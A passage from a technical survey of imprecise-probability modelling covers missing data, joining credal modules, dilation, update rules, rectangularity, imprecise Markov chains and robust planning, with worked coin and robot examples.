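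A courier who would rather not log late deliveries breaks this assumption. If nothing is known about why entries are missing, the agent has to consider every way of filling them in. The number of late deliveries is then between 40 and 50, which gives [40/102, 52/102], or about [0.39, 0.51]. More data of the same kind narrow this range only slightly. If a tenth of the entries are always blank, it approaches [0.40, 0.50].

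*Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2009) combines the two approaches. Its rule ignores gaps known to arise at random and takes the minimum and maximum over all ways of filling in the others. If a disk failure erased 6 of the 10 entries at random and the courier left 4 blank, the agent drops the 6 and fills in the 4 in every possible way. This gives [40/96, 46/96], or about [0.42, 0.48]. Zaffalon and Miranda prove that the rule is coherent, so using it cannot make the agent inconsistent.

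The rule applies to using a model as well as to learning one. Their example is a medical network with eight yes-or-no variables, in which a doctor wants the probability of lung cancer and knows the values of two of the other seven variables. If nobody knows why the remaining five values are missing, the doctor must check all 2⁵ = 32 ways of filling them in. If three of them are missing at random, only the four completions of the other two matter. If the doctor also knows that exactly one of those two is a "yes", only two completions are left.

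Zaffalon and Miranda stress that an agent usually cannot learn from the data why entries are missing, although its conclusions may depend on the reason. The agent faces the same obstacle as with the two laboratories, because it never sees a missing value together with the fact that it is missing. In both cases, a conservative agent considers every possible link unless it knows something about the mechanism.

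### Components that share a variable

In a credal network, each variable's probabilities come from exactly one module. The courier's module gives the chance of a late delivery for each state of the road, and only the highway authority's module gives probabilities for the state of the road. Modules learned separately often cover some of the same variables. If the courier also keeps records of blocked roads, both modules give a range for the probability that the road is blocked, and the two ranges may differ.

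For single distributions, a *composition operator* joins two overlapping components. Let P₁ describe X and Y, and P₂ describe Y and Z. Then

(P₁ ▷ P₂)(x, y, z) = P₁(x, y) · P₂(y, z) / P₂(y)

The composition operator takes the joint distribution of X and Y from the first component and the conditional distribution of Z given Y from the second. It also assumes that X and Z are independent given Y, which neither component can establish. Vejnarová and Kratochvíl (2017), in *Composition of Credal Sets via Polyhedral Geometry*, extend the operator to credal sets. For components with the same marginal credal set for Y, they combine each member of the first set with every member of the second that gives Y the same distribution, and take the convex hull. Both components can be recovered from the result, and their order makes no difference. In the paper's example, the probability for Y ranges over [0.2,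 0.5] in both components, and the joint model has eight extreme points.

Agreement between pairs of modules does not ensure that all of them fit together. Suppose X, Y and Z are fair coins, and three modules specify that X and Y always differ, that Y and Z always differ, and that X and Z always differ. Any two modules agree about the coin they share, but three coins cannot all differ from one another. *Information algebras in the theory of imprecise probabilities* (2021) presents a theorem of Miranda and Zaffalon that modules which agree pairwise on their shared variables have a joint model if they satisfy the *running intersection property*. This means that the modules can be listed in an order where the variables each new module shares with any earlier modules all belong to a single earlier module. Modules linked in a chain have this property. The three modules in the example form a loop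 and lack it.

When two components have different sets of distributions for Y, the result depends on the order in which they are composed. Vejnarová and Kratochvíl keep the first component unchanged and match each of its distributions with those in the second that have the closest marginal for Y. In one example, the first component gives a probability range of [0.2, 0.6] for Y and the second gives [0.3, 0.5]. Composing them in this order keeps [0.2, 0.6] and produces 23 extreme points, while the reverse order keeps [0.3, 0.5] and produces 16. If the second component gives probability zero to a value of Y that is possible under the first, the operator may drop the second component's information about Z and allow every extension of the first.

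This rule always gives an answer, which is convenient for software but can hide a problem. If both modules are reliable, the true chance of Y is in both ranges, so the agent should use [0.3, 0.5] in either order. If the ranges did not overlap, as with [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4], at least one module would be wrong or the two would describe different conditions. Taking the nearest distribution would hide the agent's best evidence of an error. It seems better to assign each shared variable to one module and use other modules' ranges for it as a check.

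### What machine-learning experiments have joined so far

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained credal predictors for different variables on separate data, joined them into one model, and tested the joint bounds. Machine-learning researchers mostly build credal sets from several predictions of the same variable. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, describe a set of predictors for the same target as a typical source of lower probabilities in the field. For example, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, train several networks from different random seeds to label the same images, and take the convex hull of their predictions. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) does this with ten networks.

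*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) comes closer, since its model produces a separate range for each of several concepts in a text, from the lowest to the highest of five predictions. But all the predictions come from one model with a shared encoder, so the concepts are not separately learned components.

The closest work on joining components comes from robotics and software verification. These fields use a *Markov decision process* to describe how a system's state changes after each action, and an interval version gives ranges for the probabilities. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) learn such ranges for a car's object detector from labelled data, then combine them with a separately built model of the brakes and the car's motion. They prove that, with high probability,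 the combined model is conservative, meaning that it does not overstate the car's safety. In tests with the detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA, their models were conservative, while simpler baselines were not. Because only the detector has imprecise probabilities, the choice between strong and epistemic independence mostly does not arise in this experiment.

Schnitzer and colleagues do join several imprecise components. Their model divides a system into parts, such as the machines in a computer network, where each machine's chance of failing depends on its neighbours. The agent learns a set of distributions for each part and multiplies them. As under strong independence, the worst case occurs at a product of extreme points, but there can be too many of these products to check. A common shortcut multiplies the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together for each combination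 of outcomes. In their example, two events, one in each of two parts, have probabilities in [0.2, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3]. The exact range for the probability that both events happen or neither does is [0.42, 0.74], but the shortcut gives [0.30, 0.82]. They replace the shortcut with *McCormick envelopes*, linear constraints that relate each product to its factors, which give the exact range in this example.

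They report that learning by parts can take orders of magnitude fewer samples than learning the whole system at once. But they assume the independence between parts as prior knowledge of the system's structure. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends learning from data to interval models of this kind, which also need a graph showing how the parts depend on each other.

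The missing experiment could use existing kinds of components. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes systems in which two networks process the same image, recognise different concepts and pass them to a shared reasoning step. One could train such networks separately, give each a credal set, and compare the joint bounds under each independence judgement with labelled images that show both concepts. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) provides a suitable test of whether some mixture of the predictors in a set is *calibrated*, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Applied to pairs of labels, this test could detect a joint model that is too narrow even when both of its components pass on their own.

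## Updating the joined model on evidence

An agent with a joined model will usually observe one part of the world at a time. Ideally, the observation would change only the module for that part. Whether this happens depends on the independence judgement and on what the agent observes.

### Evidence about a single module

Under strong independence, evidence about one module does not change the others. Every extreme point of the joint model is a product p(x)q(y), and conditioning it on an event E that concerns only X gives p(x | E)q(y). In the camera example from the first section, a reading of heads moved the range for X from [0.4, 0.5] to [0.857, 0.9]. If Y is a coin strongly independent of X, its range stays the same, and the updated joint model is the strong product of the new component for X and the old one for Y.

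One-way irrelevance gives no such protection against the direction of the judgement. Let X be a fair coin that is irrelevant to a Knightian coin Y, with no judgement the other way. Y then has a chance of heads q_H after heads on X and q_T after tails, and both can be anything from 0 to 1. If Y lands heads, the probability that X landed heads is

q_H / (q_H + q_T)

This is 0 if q_H = 0 and q_T = 1, and 1 if q_H = 1 and q_T = 0. Seeing heads on Y therefore widens the fair coin's probability of heads from exactly 0.5 to [0, 1], and seeing tails on Y does the same. This result is reasonable only if someone may have set Y after looking at X.

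Strong independence no longer keeps the modules separate once the agent observes a common effect, something that depends on both. Liell-Cock and Staton give an example with two children, one human and one adopted from another planet. The human child is a boy with probability 1/2, and nothing is known about the alien child's sex. The agent learns that at least one is a boy. If the alien is a boy, this evidence gives no information about the human child, so the probability that both are boys is 1/2. If the alien is a girl, that probability is 0. The probability that both are boys therefore has the range [0, 1/2].

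The same observation moves the human child's probability of being a boy from 0.5 to [0.5, 1]. If the agent had instead learned that neither child is a boy, that probability would have dropped to 0. So observing a common effect may spread ignorance between its causes or remove it, depending on the outcome.

The programming language IMP conditions on the observation separately for each setting of the named unknowns and discards any setting that makes the observation impossible. The unknowns keep their names, so the updated component can still share them with other modules.

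### A fair coin that loses its precision

In the worst case, ignorance spreads whatever the agent sees. An observation *dilates* an event A if, for every possible outcome h,

L(A | h) < L(A) ≤ U(A) < U(A | h)

where L and U are the lower and upper probabilities. The old range lies strictly inside each of the new ones.

Let X be a fair coin, let Y have a chance of heads q in [0.4, 0.6], and let the two be strongly independent. Z is true if they land differently. The probability of Z is 0.5(1 − q) + 0.5q, which is exactly 0.5 for every q. Bayes' rule then gives

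P(X heads | Z true) = 0.5(1 − q)/0.5 = 1 − q
P(X heads | Z false) = 0.5q/0.5 = q

Both probabilities range over [0.4, 0.6]. The agent started with a precise probability of 0.5 for X, and it loses this precision whichever value of Z it sees. If Y is wholly unknown, the probability of X widens from 0.5 to [0, 1]. Y's range does not change in either case.

No single member of the credal set behaves this way. Under the member with q = 0.6, the probability of X falls to 0.4 if Z is true and rises to 0.6 if Z is false, and these average to 0.5. Dilation occurs because the same finding about Z raises the probability of X under some members and lowers it under others. The lower bound of 0.4 therefore comes from the member with q = 0.6 when Z is true and from the member with q = 0.4 when Z is false.

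### Conditions for dilation

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. Their conditions for dilation concern the correlation between A and each outcome h. Under a member p, A and h are positively correlated if p(A and h) is greater than p(A)p(h), and negatively correlated if it is smaller.

- *Sufficient:* for every h, some member at the lower bound for A makes A and h negatively correlated, and some member at the upper bound makes them positively correlated.
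- *Necessary:* for every h, all members that attain the lower bound for A after h make the two negatively correlated, and all that attain the upper bound make them positively correlated.
- *Also necessary, for closed convex sets:* for every h, some member makes A and h independent.

The sufficient condition works because, when A and h are negatively correlated under a member, learning h lowers that member's probability for A. If that probability was already at the lower bound, it falls below the bound. In the coin example, every member assigns heads on X a probability of 0.5, which is both the lower and the upper bound. Heads on X and the truth of Z are negatively correlated under members with q above 0.5 and positively correlated under those with q below 0.5.

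When A starts with an exact probability, as here, an observation dilates A exactly when, for each outcome, some members revise A upwards and others revise it downwards. If Y's range had been [0.4, 0.5], a true Z would have moved X to [0.5, 0.6] and a false Z would have moved it to [0.4, 0.5]. X would have become less precise either way, but this would not be dilation because the members would agree on the direction of each revision.

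For events with imprecise probabilities, a gap remains between the sufficient and the necessary conditions. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, proposed to close it by requiring the right correlation for all members near the conditional bounds, as well as for those that attain them. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that this fails. Their credal set consists of two distributions and the mixtures of them:

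| | P₀ | P₁ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/8 | 1/4 | [0.25, 0.625] |
| A after outcome 1 | 3/11 | 5/6 | [0.273, 0.833] |
| A after outcome 2 | 12/13 | 1/18 | [0.056, 0.923] |

The proposed condition holds, but the observation does not dilate A, since 0.273 is above 0.25. Correlation depends on how a member's new probability compares with its own old one, whereas dilation depends on how it compares with the bounds of the whole set. Nielsen and Stewart cite Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, for a correct condition for observations with two outcomes. The counterexample matters less for a modeller than for the theorem, because the range for A still widens whichever outcome is observed.

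### Dilation as a sign of dependence

Only the link between dilation and dependence survives from Pedersen and Wheeler's account. If A is independent of the observation under every distribution in the set, dilation is impossible. They argue that apparent counterexamples rest on confusing one kind of independence with another. In the coin example, X is independent of Y, but X is independent of Z only if q is exactly 0.5.

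In 2010 the philosopher Roger White used a version of this example to argue against credal sets, since it seems absurd that an agent could learn anything about a fair coin from hearing that it matched a coin the agent knows nothing about. James Joyce replied that the announcement is highly relevant evidence. The agent could treat it as independent of the fair coin only if every member of the credal set kept X at 0.5, and the agent has no justification for that.

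No single credal set can satisfy the compromise Pedersen and Wheeler propose, in which the announcement is irrelevant to the fair coin, X, but X is relevant to the announcement. Since X has a probability of exactly 0.5 of landing heads, irrelevance forces every member of the set to keep that probability at 0.5 after either announcement. Every member then factorises, so X is also irrelevant to the announcement. The second coin lands heads if X lands heads and the coins match, or if X lands tails and they differ, so its probability of heads would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The unknown coin has become a fair one in their model, so Joyce seems to be right about this case.

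Their distinction between *proper* and *improper* dilation is more useful. Dilation is improper when the model leaves out something the agent knows about how the events are related. If two fair coins are joined under unknown interaction, learning how one landed dilates the probability of heads on the other from 1/2 to [0, 1]. This is correct if one coin may control the other, but it is a modelling mistake if the agent knows that they landed in different cities.

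### Would a rational agent pay not to know?

Dilation conflicts with a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that, for an agent with a single distribution, free information never lowers the expected value of a later decision. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, use the name "Good's principle" for the resulting advice to delay a final decision if one can first learn the outcome of a relevant experiment at no cost.

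Suppose a bet wins 11 if X lands heads and loses 10 if it lands tails. Before the agent sees Z, the bet's expectation is exactly 0.5, so the agent accepts. Once the agent sees Z, whatever its value, the expectation ranges from −1.6 to 2.6, with Y in [0.4, 0.6]. An agent that maximises its lower expectation then declines the bet and gets 0. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 0.5 to avoid seeing Z.

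This is hard to defend. If the agent pays 0.3 and then takes the bet, its expected payoff is 0.2. It could instead have looked at Z for free, ignored it and taken the bet, for an expected payoff of 0.5. The second plan is better under every distribution in the agent's own credal set, so the agent cannot justify the payment as caution.

However, this comparison assumes that the bet is available whatever the value of Z. Suppose a bookmaker knows that Y's chance is 0.6 and offers the bet only when the coins differ. X then lands heads with probability 0.4, and anyone who accepts loses 1.6 on average. An agent that kept its probability at 0.5 would accept every time, while the dilated agent declines. No bookmaker can select the bad cases before anyone sees Z, so the wider range afterwards reflects a real vulnerability. This fits Pedersen and Wheeler's description of proper dilation as a warning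 about a possible interaction.

Pedersen and Wheeler also discuss a repeated game, suggested by Clark Glymour, in which the agent guesses how X landed whenever the coins match. If the agent always guesses heads, an opponent can bankrupt it by choosing a suitable bias for Y. If it tosses another fair coin to decide, its expected loss is zero whatever the bias. They count this in favour of staying at 0.5. But an agent at 0.5 is indifferent between the two strategies, so only an agent with the wider range has a reason to toss the extra coin.

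These cases suggest that the problem lies more in the decision rule than in the beliefs. Under E-admissibility, accepting and declining are both permissible after learning Z, since each is best under some distribution in the set. The agent then has no compelling reason to pay to remain ignorant, but it may still decline. Committing to a plan before seeing the evidence gives a firmer guarantee, but sometimes requires the agent to act against its updated beliefs. The next section discusses this problem of dynamic consistency.

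*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) separates two quantities that people in the dispute tend to conflate. One is the value of information for a particular decision rule, which is −0.5 for the cautious agent above. The other is the range of ordinary values of information across the credal set, treating each member as if it were the only one. If q is 0.5, seeing Z is worth nothing. If q is 0.6, the agent should bet only when Z is false, which has an expectation of 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.3, so seeing Z is worth 0.8. The range is [0, 0.8], so the value is not negative under any member.

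Fischer (2025), in *Time-Slice Bayesianism as a Potential Solution to the Problem of Dilation*, questions the intuition behind the objection. On this view, an agent's beliefs at any moment depend on its total evidence and a fundamental prior, not on what it believed a moment earlier. The agent answers two different questions, one about X and one about X given Z, and its answer to the second is wider, but neither answer has become less precise. This makes dilation look less strange, but the agent can still compare the two answers in advance, so the betting problem remains.

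### Other ways to update

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine avoiding dilation either by changing the update rule or by forbidding the credal sets that lead to it. The second approach seems poorly suited to a modular model. In the coin example, it would allow Y the range [0.4, 0.5] but not [0.4, 0.6], merely because another module contains a fair coin.

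There are several update rules to choose from. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, stress that no single operation counts as "the" update of an imprecise model. Three options are:

- *Elementwise conditioning*, used so far, updates every member that gave the evidence positive probability.
- *Maximum-likelihood updating* keeps only the members that gave the evidence the highest probability, and conditions those.
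- *Intermediate rules* keep each member whose probability for the evidence is at least some fraction α of the highest. Setting α to 1 gives maximum-likelihood updating, and lowering it towards 0 approaches elementwise conditioning.

None of these rules helps with the two coins. Every member of the set gives Z a probability of exactly 0.5, so no rule discards any member, and the probability of X still ends up in [0.4, 0.6].

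The rules give different answers in the earlier Monty Hall example, where the car is behind the contestant's door with probability 1/3. Let h be the unknown probability that the host opens door 2 when the car is behind the contestant's door. If the host opens door 2, a member's probability for the contestant's door becomes h/(1 + h). If the host opens door 3, it becomes (1 − h)/(2 − h).

| Rule | Contestant's door, whichever door the host opens |
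|---|---|
| Elementwise | [0, 1/2] |
| Intermediate, α = 0.75 | [1/3, 1/2] |
| Intermediate, α = 0.9 | [4/9, 1/2] |
| Maximum likelihood | exactly 1/2 |

Elementwise conditioning dilates the probability, although switching still wins at least half the time. Maximum-likelihood updating avoids dilation but leads to a *sure loss*, which is worse. The agent would sell a ticket on the contestant's door for 1/3 beforehand and buy it back for 1/2 afterwards, losing 1/6 whichever door the host opens. The intermediate rules also lead to a sure loss once α exceeds 0.75. Caprio and colleagues cite Gong and Meng (2021) on how alternative conditioning rules can lead to dilation and sure loss.

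Another advantage of elementwise conditioning is that if the credal set contains the true distribution, the updated set contains that distribution conditioned on the evidence. The other rules may discard the true distribution because the evidence was somewhat unlikely under it.

### Updating before or after joining

Suppose each module's owner updates it on local evidence, and the agent then joins the updated modules. Does this give the same model as joining first and updating afterwards?

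With the strong product and separate evidence about X and Y, elementwise conditioning passes this test because conditioning a product conditions each factor. Maximum-likelihood updating also passes, because the joint probability of the evidence is a product and is highest when both factors are at their highest.

Intermediate rules fail, even if the agent applies them only to the products and adds the mixtures later. Suppose α is 0.5 and each of two modules has a member that gives the module's evidence half the highest probability that any member gives it. Each module's owner keeps that member, but the product of the two members gives the combined evidence only a quarter of the highest probability, so an agent that joins the modules before updating discards it. Updating the modules first leaves a larger set, which is the safer error.

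The irrelevant product reverses part of this ranking. Let the fair coin X again be irrelevant to the Knightian coin Y, and let Y land heads. Updating the parts separately leaves X at 0.5, because its owner has seen nothing. Joining first gives these results:

| Rule | X after joining and then seeing Y | Same as updating first? |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise | [0, 1] | No |
| Intermediate, α = 0.75 | [1/3, 2/3] | No |
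| Maximum likelihood | 0.5 | Yes |

Maximum-likelihood updating agrees, but it relies on a strong conclusion from one toss, that Y was certain to land heads after either result of X. The evidence is most probable in that case, and Y then carries no information about X.

The rule's result also depends on how the evidence is batched. For example, suppose a coin with an unknown but fixed chance of heads in [0.4, 0.5] lands heads once and then tails three times. Updating after each toss discards every value except 0.5 after the first toss, and the later tosses cannot restore the others. Updating on all four tosses at once selects 0.4. Modules that receive the same data in different batches could therefore end up with incompatible beliefs. Elementwise conditioning gives the same result in either case.

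None of the three rules works when the agent observes a common effect, because neither owner can process it alone. Suppose the agent learns that X and Y differ, works out the new range of [0.4, 0.6] for each, stores these ranges as the updated components, and joins them again under strong independence. The new model gives a match a probability between 0.48 and 0.52, although the agent has seen that the coins do not match. To avoid this, the agent can keep the original components, store the observation separately as a constraint on both, and condition the joint model whenever it needs an answer. In a tree, message passing does this without building the whole joint model. The infra-Bayesian update, which a later section describes, also records what the agent stood to gain or lose had the observation turned out differently.

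### Noticing that ignorance has spread

A modeller can check for dilation before the agent observes anything, because the definition covers every outcome. The check must compare the bounds after each outcome with the bounds before the observation. Comparing only the bounds after different outcomes can make Z look irrelevant in the coin example, because X has the range [0.4, 0.6] whether Z is true or false. Cozman warns against defining irrelevance by that comparison alone, since an observation would then count as irrelevant even if every outcome turned a precisely known variable into a wholly unknown one.

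The smallest increase in the width of the probability range across all outcomes measures how much precision the agent is sure to lose. It is 0.2 for X when Y's probability is in [0.4, 0.6], and 1 when Y's probability is completely unknown. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman used this measure in the 1990s. Pedersen and Wheeler object that it can be positive without dilation, as in Nielsen and Stewart's example. This is an advantage when the measure serves as a warning, because the modeller wants to know about any certain loss of precision.

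The observations most suspected of causing dilation are those that compare a well-understood module with a poorly understood one, as when a monitor shows only that two sensors disagree. To find the source, the modeller can fix one unknown probability at a time and see whether the range collapses. Fixing the probability of Y at 0.6 makes the probability of X exactly 0.4 when Z is true, which identifies Y's module as the source. If the modeller then finds that the joint model left out a known fact about how the modules are connected, adding that fact may remove the dilation.

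Otherwise the agent needs better data about Y, and more observations of the same kind may not help. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in some robust Bayesian models dilation persists as data accumulate. It would persist with the two coins if the agent recorded only Z, because Z is true half the time whatever Y's bias is. Even a million such records would leave the range for Y's probability at [0.4, 0.6]. Recording Y itself would narrow that range, and X's range after learning Z would narrow too.

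## Predicting and planning over many time steps

A world model usually predicts the future by applying the same component at every step. Given the current state, the component produces a credal set for the next state, and the agent repeats this from each state it might reach. The modeller has to decide whether the component's unknown chances stay the same from one use to the next.

### A robot that moves twice

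Liell-Cock and Staton describe a robot that has to pass through a middle position to get from a start to a goal. Each move advances it one position with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and otherwise leaves it where it is. We want the probability that it is in the middle after two moves, which happens if exactly one move succeeds.

Let p be the chance that the first move succeeds. In Liell-Cock and Staton's program, the second move has its own chance q, which is the same wherever the robot stands. Then

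P(middle) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The extremes occur when p and q are at the ends of their range. The probability is 0.48 if both are 0.6, 0.18 if both are 0.9, and 0.42 if one is 0.6 and the other 0.9. The bounds are therefore [0.18, 0.48].

Now suppose that the second move's chance may depend on the position, with value a at the start and b in the middle. Then

P(middle) = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

This is smallest when a is 0.6 and b is 0.9, where it equals 0.6 − 0.5p, which is 0.15 at p = 0.9. It is largest when a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, where it equals 0.9 − 0.5p, which is 0.60 at p = 0.6. So the bounds widen to [0.15, 0.60].

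The first model suits a robot whose success depends on its motor, and the second suits one whose success depends on the floor under it. The choice of model can change a decision. Suppose an agent must decide whether to send the robot across a road, and scores 10 if the robot reaches the other side, −7 if it ends in the middle and 0 if it never sets out. If the second move has the same chance of success from every position, crossing has a lower expectation of 3.6 − 3.36 = 0.24, so a cautious agent sends the robot. If that chance may depend on the position, the lower expectation is 3.6 − 4.2 = −0.6, so the agent does not send it.

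### Rectangularity and backward recursion

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced the term *rectangularity* in 2003 for a property of sets of distributions over sequences of events. A distribution can be built from such a set by using one member's distribution for the first step and then, after each possible result, any member's distribution for the remaining steps. The member used can differ from result to result. The set is rectangular if it contains every distribution built this way.

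The floor model is rectangular, but the motor model is not. One member of the motor model gives the second move a chance of 0.9 in both positions, and another gives it 0.6 in both, but no member gives it 0.9 at the start and 0.6 in the middle.

Rectangularity lets an agent compute worst cases backwards from the end. Let V_t(s) be the lowest expected final score if the system is in state s at time t, and let M_s be the credal set for the next state. Then

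V_t(s) = min over p in M_s of Σ p(s′) V_{t+1}(s′)

For the robot, the final score is 1 in the middle and 0 elsewhere. Before the second move, V is 0.6 at the start and 0.1 in the middle. Before the first move, V at the start is 0.15, the minimum of 0.1p + 0.6(1 − p). Over twenty moves, the floor model has 39 unknown chances and more than 500 billion combinations of their extreme values, but the recursion takes only 39 small minimisations. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, used such recursions for planning, where the agent also picks the action in each state whose worst-case value is highest.

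If a set is not rectangular, the recursion gives the bounds for the smallest rectangular set that contains it. For the motor model, it returns [0.15, 0.60] instead of [0.18, 0.48]. These bounds are safe but wider than necessary, because the recursion does not use the agent's knowledge that the same motor drives the robot in both positions.

### Plans that the agent will still want to follow

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it never makes a plan that it will predictably want to abandon. Agents that maximise their lower expectation can be dynamically inconsistent when their set of probability distributions is not rectangular.

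Suppose an agent with the motor model holds a ticket that pays 1 if the robot ends in the middle. The ticket's lower expectation is 0.18. After the first move, a buyer makes an offer. If the robot has reached the middle, the ticket's lower expectation is 0.10 and the buyer offers 0.11. If the robot is still at the start, the lower expectation is 0.60 and the buyer offers 0.61. The agent sells in either case. But before the first move, the plan to sell has a lower expectation of 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.61 = 0.16, so the agent would rather keep the ticket and would pay up to 0.02 to prevent itself from selling later.

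The conflict arises because the two later worst cases are incompatible. The value of 0.10 is calculated with a 0.9 chance that the second move succeeds, and the value of 0.60 with a 0.6 chance. Before the first move, the agent takes into account that the chance cannot be both.

With the floor model, keeping the ticket has a lower expectation of 0.15 from the outset, so the agent plans to sell and does. The agent's plan and later choice agree in this way for every rectangular set, as long as the agent conditions each member separately. It can then compute a plan's lower expectation by finding the plan's lower expectation after each possible first result and taking the lower expectation of those values. So a plan that is at least as good as another after every first result is also at least as good beforehand.

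The same remedy works for the fair coin whose probability dilated in the previous section. A rectangular set lets X's chance of heads vary over [0.4, 0.6] separately after each value of Z, so X has this range even before the agent sees Z. The agent then declines the bet on X from the start and has no reason to pay to avoid seeing Z. But it gives up its knowledge that the coin is fair. If the agent can commit to a plan in advance and can find the best one, keeping that knowledge seems better.

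Rectangularity allows learning, because the range for the next step may depend on everything observed so far. Most planning models rule out learning by making the range depend only on the current state. A modeller can restore some learning by adding a count of past successes to the state and letting the range narrow as the count grows. This adds many states, and the unknown chance may still take a different value within its range after each history.

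### Three kinds of imprecise Markov chain

In a *Markov chain*, the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. A *transition matrix* lists these distributions, with one row for each state. An *imprecise Markov chain* has a credal set for each row, and the modeller can combine any choice of rows. Škulj (2025), in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*, distinguishes three interpretations:

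- *One fixed unknown matrix.* The same matrix applies at every step.
- *Strong independence.* The matrix may change from step to step, but the next state still depends only on the current one.
- *Epistemic irrelevance.* The distribution of the next state may depend on the whole history, as long as it stays in the current state's credal set.

Each set of processes contains the one before it, so the bounds cannot narrow from the first to the third. The motor model fits none of the three because its rows are linked. The following table gives upper bounds for the robot when each position has its own range of [0.6, 0.9].

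| Query | Fixed matrix | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being in the middle after two moves | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected number of moves to reach the goal | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Probability of being in the middle after exactly two of the first three moves | 0.256 | 0.333 | 0.36 |

The first query concerns the state at a single time. T'Joens and De Bock (2021), in *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains*, report that irrelevance and strong independence always agree on such queries, and that the recursion above gives the exact bounds. They use complete independence, which gives the same bounds as strong independence. A fixed matrix can give narrower bounds, because the robot's chance at the start must be the same for both moves. With a chance s at the start and 0.6 in the middle, the probability is 1.4s − s², which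 peaks at 0.49 when s is 0.7. Because 0.7 is inside the range of s, checking only the extreme matrices would miss this maximum.

For the second query, the *expected hitting time*, all three agree. *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Krak, T'Joens and De Bock, 2019) proves this for every imprecise Markov chain whose row credal sets are closed and convex, and does the same for the probability of ever reaching a given set of states. The robot takes longest on average, 2/0.6 moves, if every move has a chance of 0.6. Because there is no deadline, the task ahead is the same whenever the robot is at a given position, so the worst row for that position is always the same. When the query concerns a fixed time, the worst row can depend on how many moves are left.

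*Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* adds a useful check.

A 2026 paper proves that the upper expected hitting time is finite exactly when the lower probability of ever reaching the target is one. An agent can therefore test whether it will certainly reach a goal before calculating how long that might take.

The third query separates all three interpretations because it depends on the path. The robot may reach the middle on the first move, stay there for the second and leave on the third. Or it may arrive on the second move and stay for the third. The third move should succeed in the first case and fail in the second, although the robot starts that move from the middle in both. Only irrelevance allows the chance of success to depend on when the robot arrived.

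As with hitting times, the three interpretations agree on long-run averages. T'Joens and De Bock prove this for averages whose limits do not depend on the initial state. In a version of their example, a courier never works two days in a row but may or may not work after a day off. If the chance of working after a day off can change over time, the upper probability that the courier works on a particular day far in the future is 1. If that chance is fixed at w, a courier who works on day 1 works on day 4 with probability w(1 − w), which is at most 1/4. But the upper expected share of days worked approaches 1/2 under all three interpretations. T'Joens and De Bock warn against using the bound for a single late day to estimate the average, which here would give 1 instead of 1/2.

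Agents also reason about the past. If an agent sees only a noisy reading at each step, the chain and its readings form a tree, so the message-passing algorithm of de Cooman and colleagues can bound the hidden states under irrelevance. But a modeller cannot use the component's forward ranges to run it backwards. In one of Škulj's examples, a system in its first state stays there with a chance of 0.2 or 0.6, but given that it is there now, the chance that it was also there one step earlier can be as low as 0.173. Škulj instead stores a credal set for each pair of successive states, which the modeller can read in either direction.

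### Planning with an unknown transition table

A Markov decision process adds actions, so its table has a row for each pair of state and action. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the table can be any member of a given set, and the agent looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest worst-case total reward. The interval processes from the section on learning are a special case. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward's weight by a factor γ < 1.

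Suppose a robot stands at a junction with two corridors. One leads to a charger, which is worth 1, and the other to a dead end. Both then lead back to the junction. The robot does not know which corridor is which, but the layout never changes. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses an abstract version of this example. With γ = 0.9, the guaranteed reward depends on how much of this knowledge the model keeps:

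| What the model keeps | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|
| Each corridor may lead to the charger or not | 0 |
| Exactly one corridor leads to the charger, but it may change between visits | 2.37 |
| Exactly one corridor leads to the charger, and it never changes | 4.29 |

The first model is *(s,a)-rectangular*, meaning each state-action pair has its own credal set. Both corridors may then be dead ends, so nothing the robot does guarantees a reward. The second model is *s-rectangular*, meaning it links the actions within a state but keeps the states separate. The robot can now toss a fair coin at each visit and find the charger half the time. With the third model, the robot can toss a coin on the first visit, remember what it finds and go to the charger on every later visit.

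The recursion cannot find this last plan, because it computes the worst case separately at each visit. A set that contains only the two possible layouts is s-rectangular, since only the junction has unknown rows. But making the set convex adds a table in which each corridor leads to the charger at random half the time on every visit, so the robot can learn nothing useful from the junction. This differs from being unsure which fixed layout is real, so a modeller who wants the agent to learn should not mix transition tables before reusing them.

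If the credal sets are convex and s-rectangular, an optimal policy needs no memory, though it may need to randomise. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, it does not need to randomise. Grand-Clément proves that these simplifications depend on rectangularity. For a closed, convex set of tables, the recursion gives the right worst case for every reward function and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular. If the set has other links between states, the recursion may still work for a particular task, but not for all tasks. This matters for a world model that an agent will use for many purposes.

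### What planning costs without rectangularity

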